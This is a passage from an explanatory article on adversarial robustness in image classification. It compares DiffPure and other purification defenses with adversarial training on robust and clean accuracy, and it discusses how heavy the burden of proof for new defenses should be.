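DiffPure kept about 43% accuracy under an exact-gradient attack, without adversarial training or a proof. That is close to the challenge network's 44% and counts against any claim that only adversarial training and provable defenses work. The mechanism is plausible, because enough noise makes an attacked image hard to tell from the original, much as in randomized smoothing. But the evidence for DiffPure is more recent and more limited. Attacks have taken 28 points off its published accuracy since 2022,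 compared with 3 off the challenge network's since 2017, and may lower it further. *FlowPure* (2025) describes DiffHammer, a newer attack that targets the vulnerable cleaning runs, as the strongest of its time. Talluri summarises work by Kassis and colleagues in which even majority votes over many cleaning runs collapsed.

Other purifiers did worse under Du and colleagues' attack. One built on a second diffusion model kept 35.29% accuracy, and one built on a different kind of generative model kept 6.08%. Designers have begun to adjust their tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates a new purifier with 200 steps of PGD, 20 draws per step and exact gradients, on the grounds that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defenses.

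### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which robust accuracy doesn't measure. Bunzel compared 186 models from four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ranking for a budget of 8/255 average 87.49% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50%. Part of that 12-point gap is due to the more modern designs of the best ordinary classifiers. The robust models average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

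The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it is 8.5 points compared with the same architectures trained normally. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it is 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models that Bunzel could match exactly. About half of all the matches are approximate, because nobody has published the ordinary accuracy of several architectures used in robustness research.

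The averages also overstate how much clean accuracy the best current methods lose. Bunzel calls all 186 models adversarially trained, but the CIFAR-10 group includes the certified CROWN-IBP network, which has very low clean accuracy, and several defenses whose robust accuracy AutoAttack reduced almost to zero. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel argues that designers should always publish the clean accuracy of a matching ordinary model, because a company that reads "84%" can't tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by 2 points or 10.

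Bunzel measured accuracy but not the computation a defense adds. Adversarial training makes every weight update several times slower, but the trained network runs as fast as any other. Test-time defenses need little or no retraining but slow every classification, by a factor of 518 in the worst of the nine cases.

Purification has higher clean accuracy than the 2017 network but not than recent ones. With 50 cleanings, DiffPure classified 93.33% of unaltered images correctly and 42.75% under attack. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture as DiffPure's classifier, trained with 20 million generated images, scores 92.44% and 67.31% on RobustBench. So far, training on generated images has improved robustness more than purifying inputs has.

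### How heavy should the burden of proof be?

One response to this record is to presume that a defense will fail unless its designers trained it on the worst case or proved its robustness. RobustBench comes close to this by excluding designs that it can't test reliably. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues justify one of the exclusions by saying that they know of no defense that achieves competitive robustness through zero gradients alone. Tramèr and colleagues take a milder view. They don't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defenses they broke are worthless, but say that anyone who believes in one of them has to support it with tests against a strong adaptive attack.

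But such rules could shut out methods that might do better, and leave the field refining a technique that reduces clean accuracy. In their study of test-time defenses, Croce and colleagues write that RobustBench's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". Two of them, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, also co-wrote the RobustBench paper. They broke nine test-time defenses but still call the approach promising, because a defense that can alter the image or its own weights for each input has more freedom than a fixed network. They also suggest that the extra computation could become a strength if the attacker needs even more of it than the defender.

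DiffPure's results so far are not encouraging for defenses that rely on making attacks require more computation. Its memory demands held attackers back until they found a shorter process to differentiate through, and checkpointing later removed the memory problem. Requiring extra computation has some practical value, but it can't justify a claim of 70% white-box robust accuracy.

Adversarial training's loss of clean accuracy is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it isn't evidence that a particular one works. The track record mainly helps in judging how much of a claimed figure to believe before independent tests, and that depends partly on the network the defense is built on. When designers add a part to an adversarially trained network, the network's own score is the best first estimate for the combination. All five such defenses in the 2022 study ended at or below their base's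 score. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others and averages the answers, is an exception. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its score from 57% to 43.9%, still 1.4 points above its base.

Past results give no similar reference point for a defense built on an ordinary classifier. Under attack, some of these defenses have kept no accuracy and DiffPure has kept over 40%, so a reader can only wait for an attack that differentiates through the whole defense. Past results are a rough guide, because attackers choose which defenses to study and may prefer the ones that look weak.

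Testing is hardest for designers whose defenses are slow, since a proper test may need hundreds of attack steps with many random draws at each. A small group may not have enough compute for this, and its first published robustness figure will then be too high, even if the group is honest. Designers can make testing easier by releasing code and weights and by reporting the base network's score under the same attack. They can also keep the defense fast enough for others to attack, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017.
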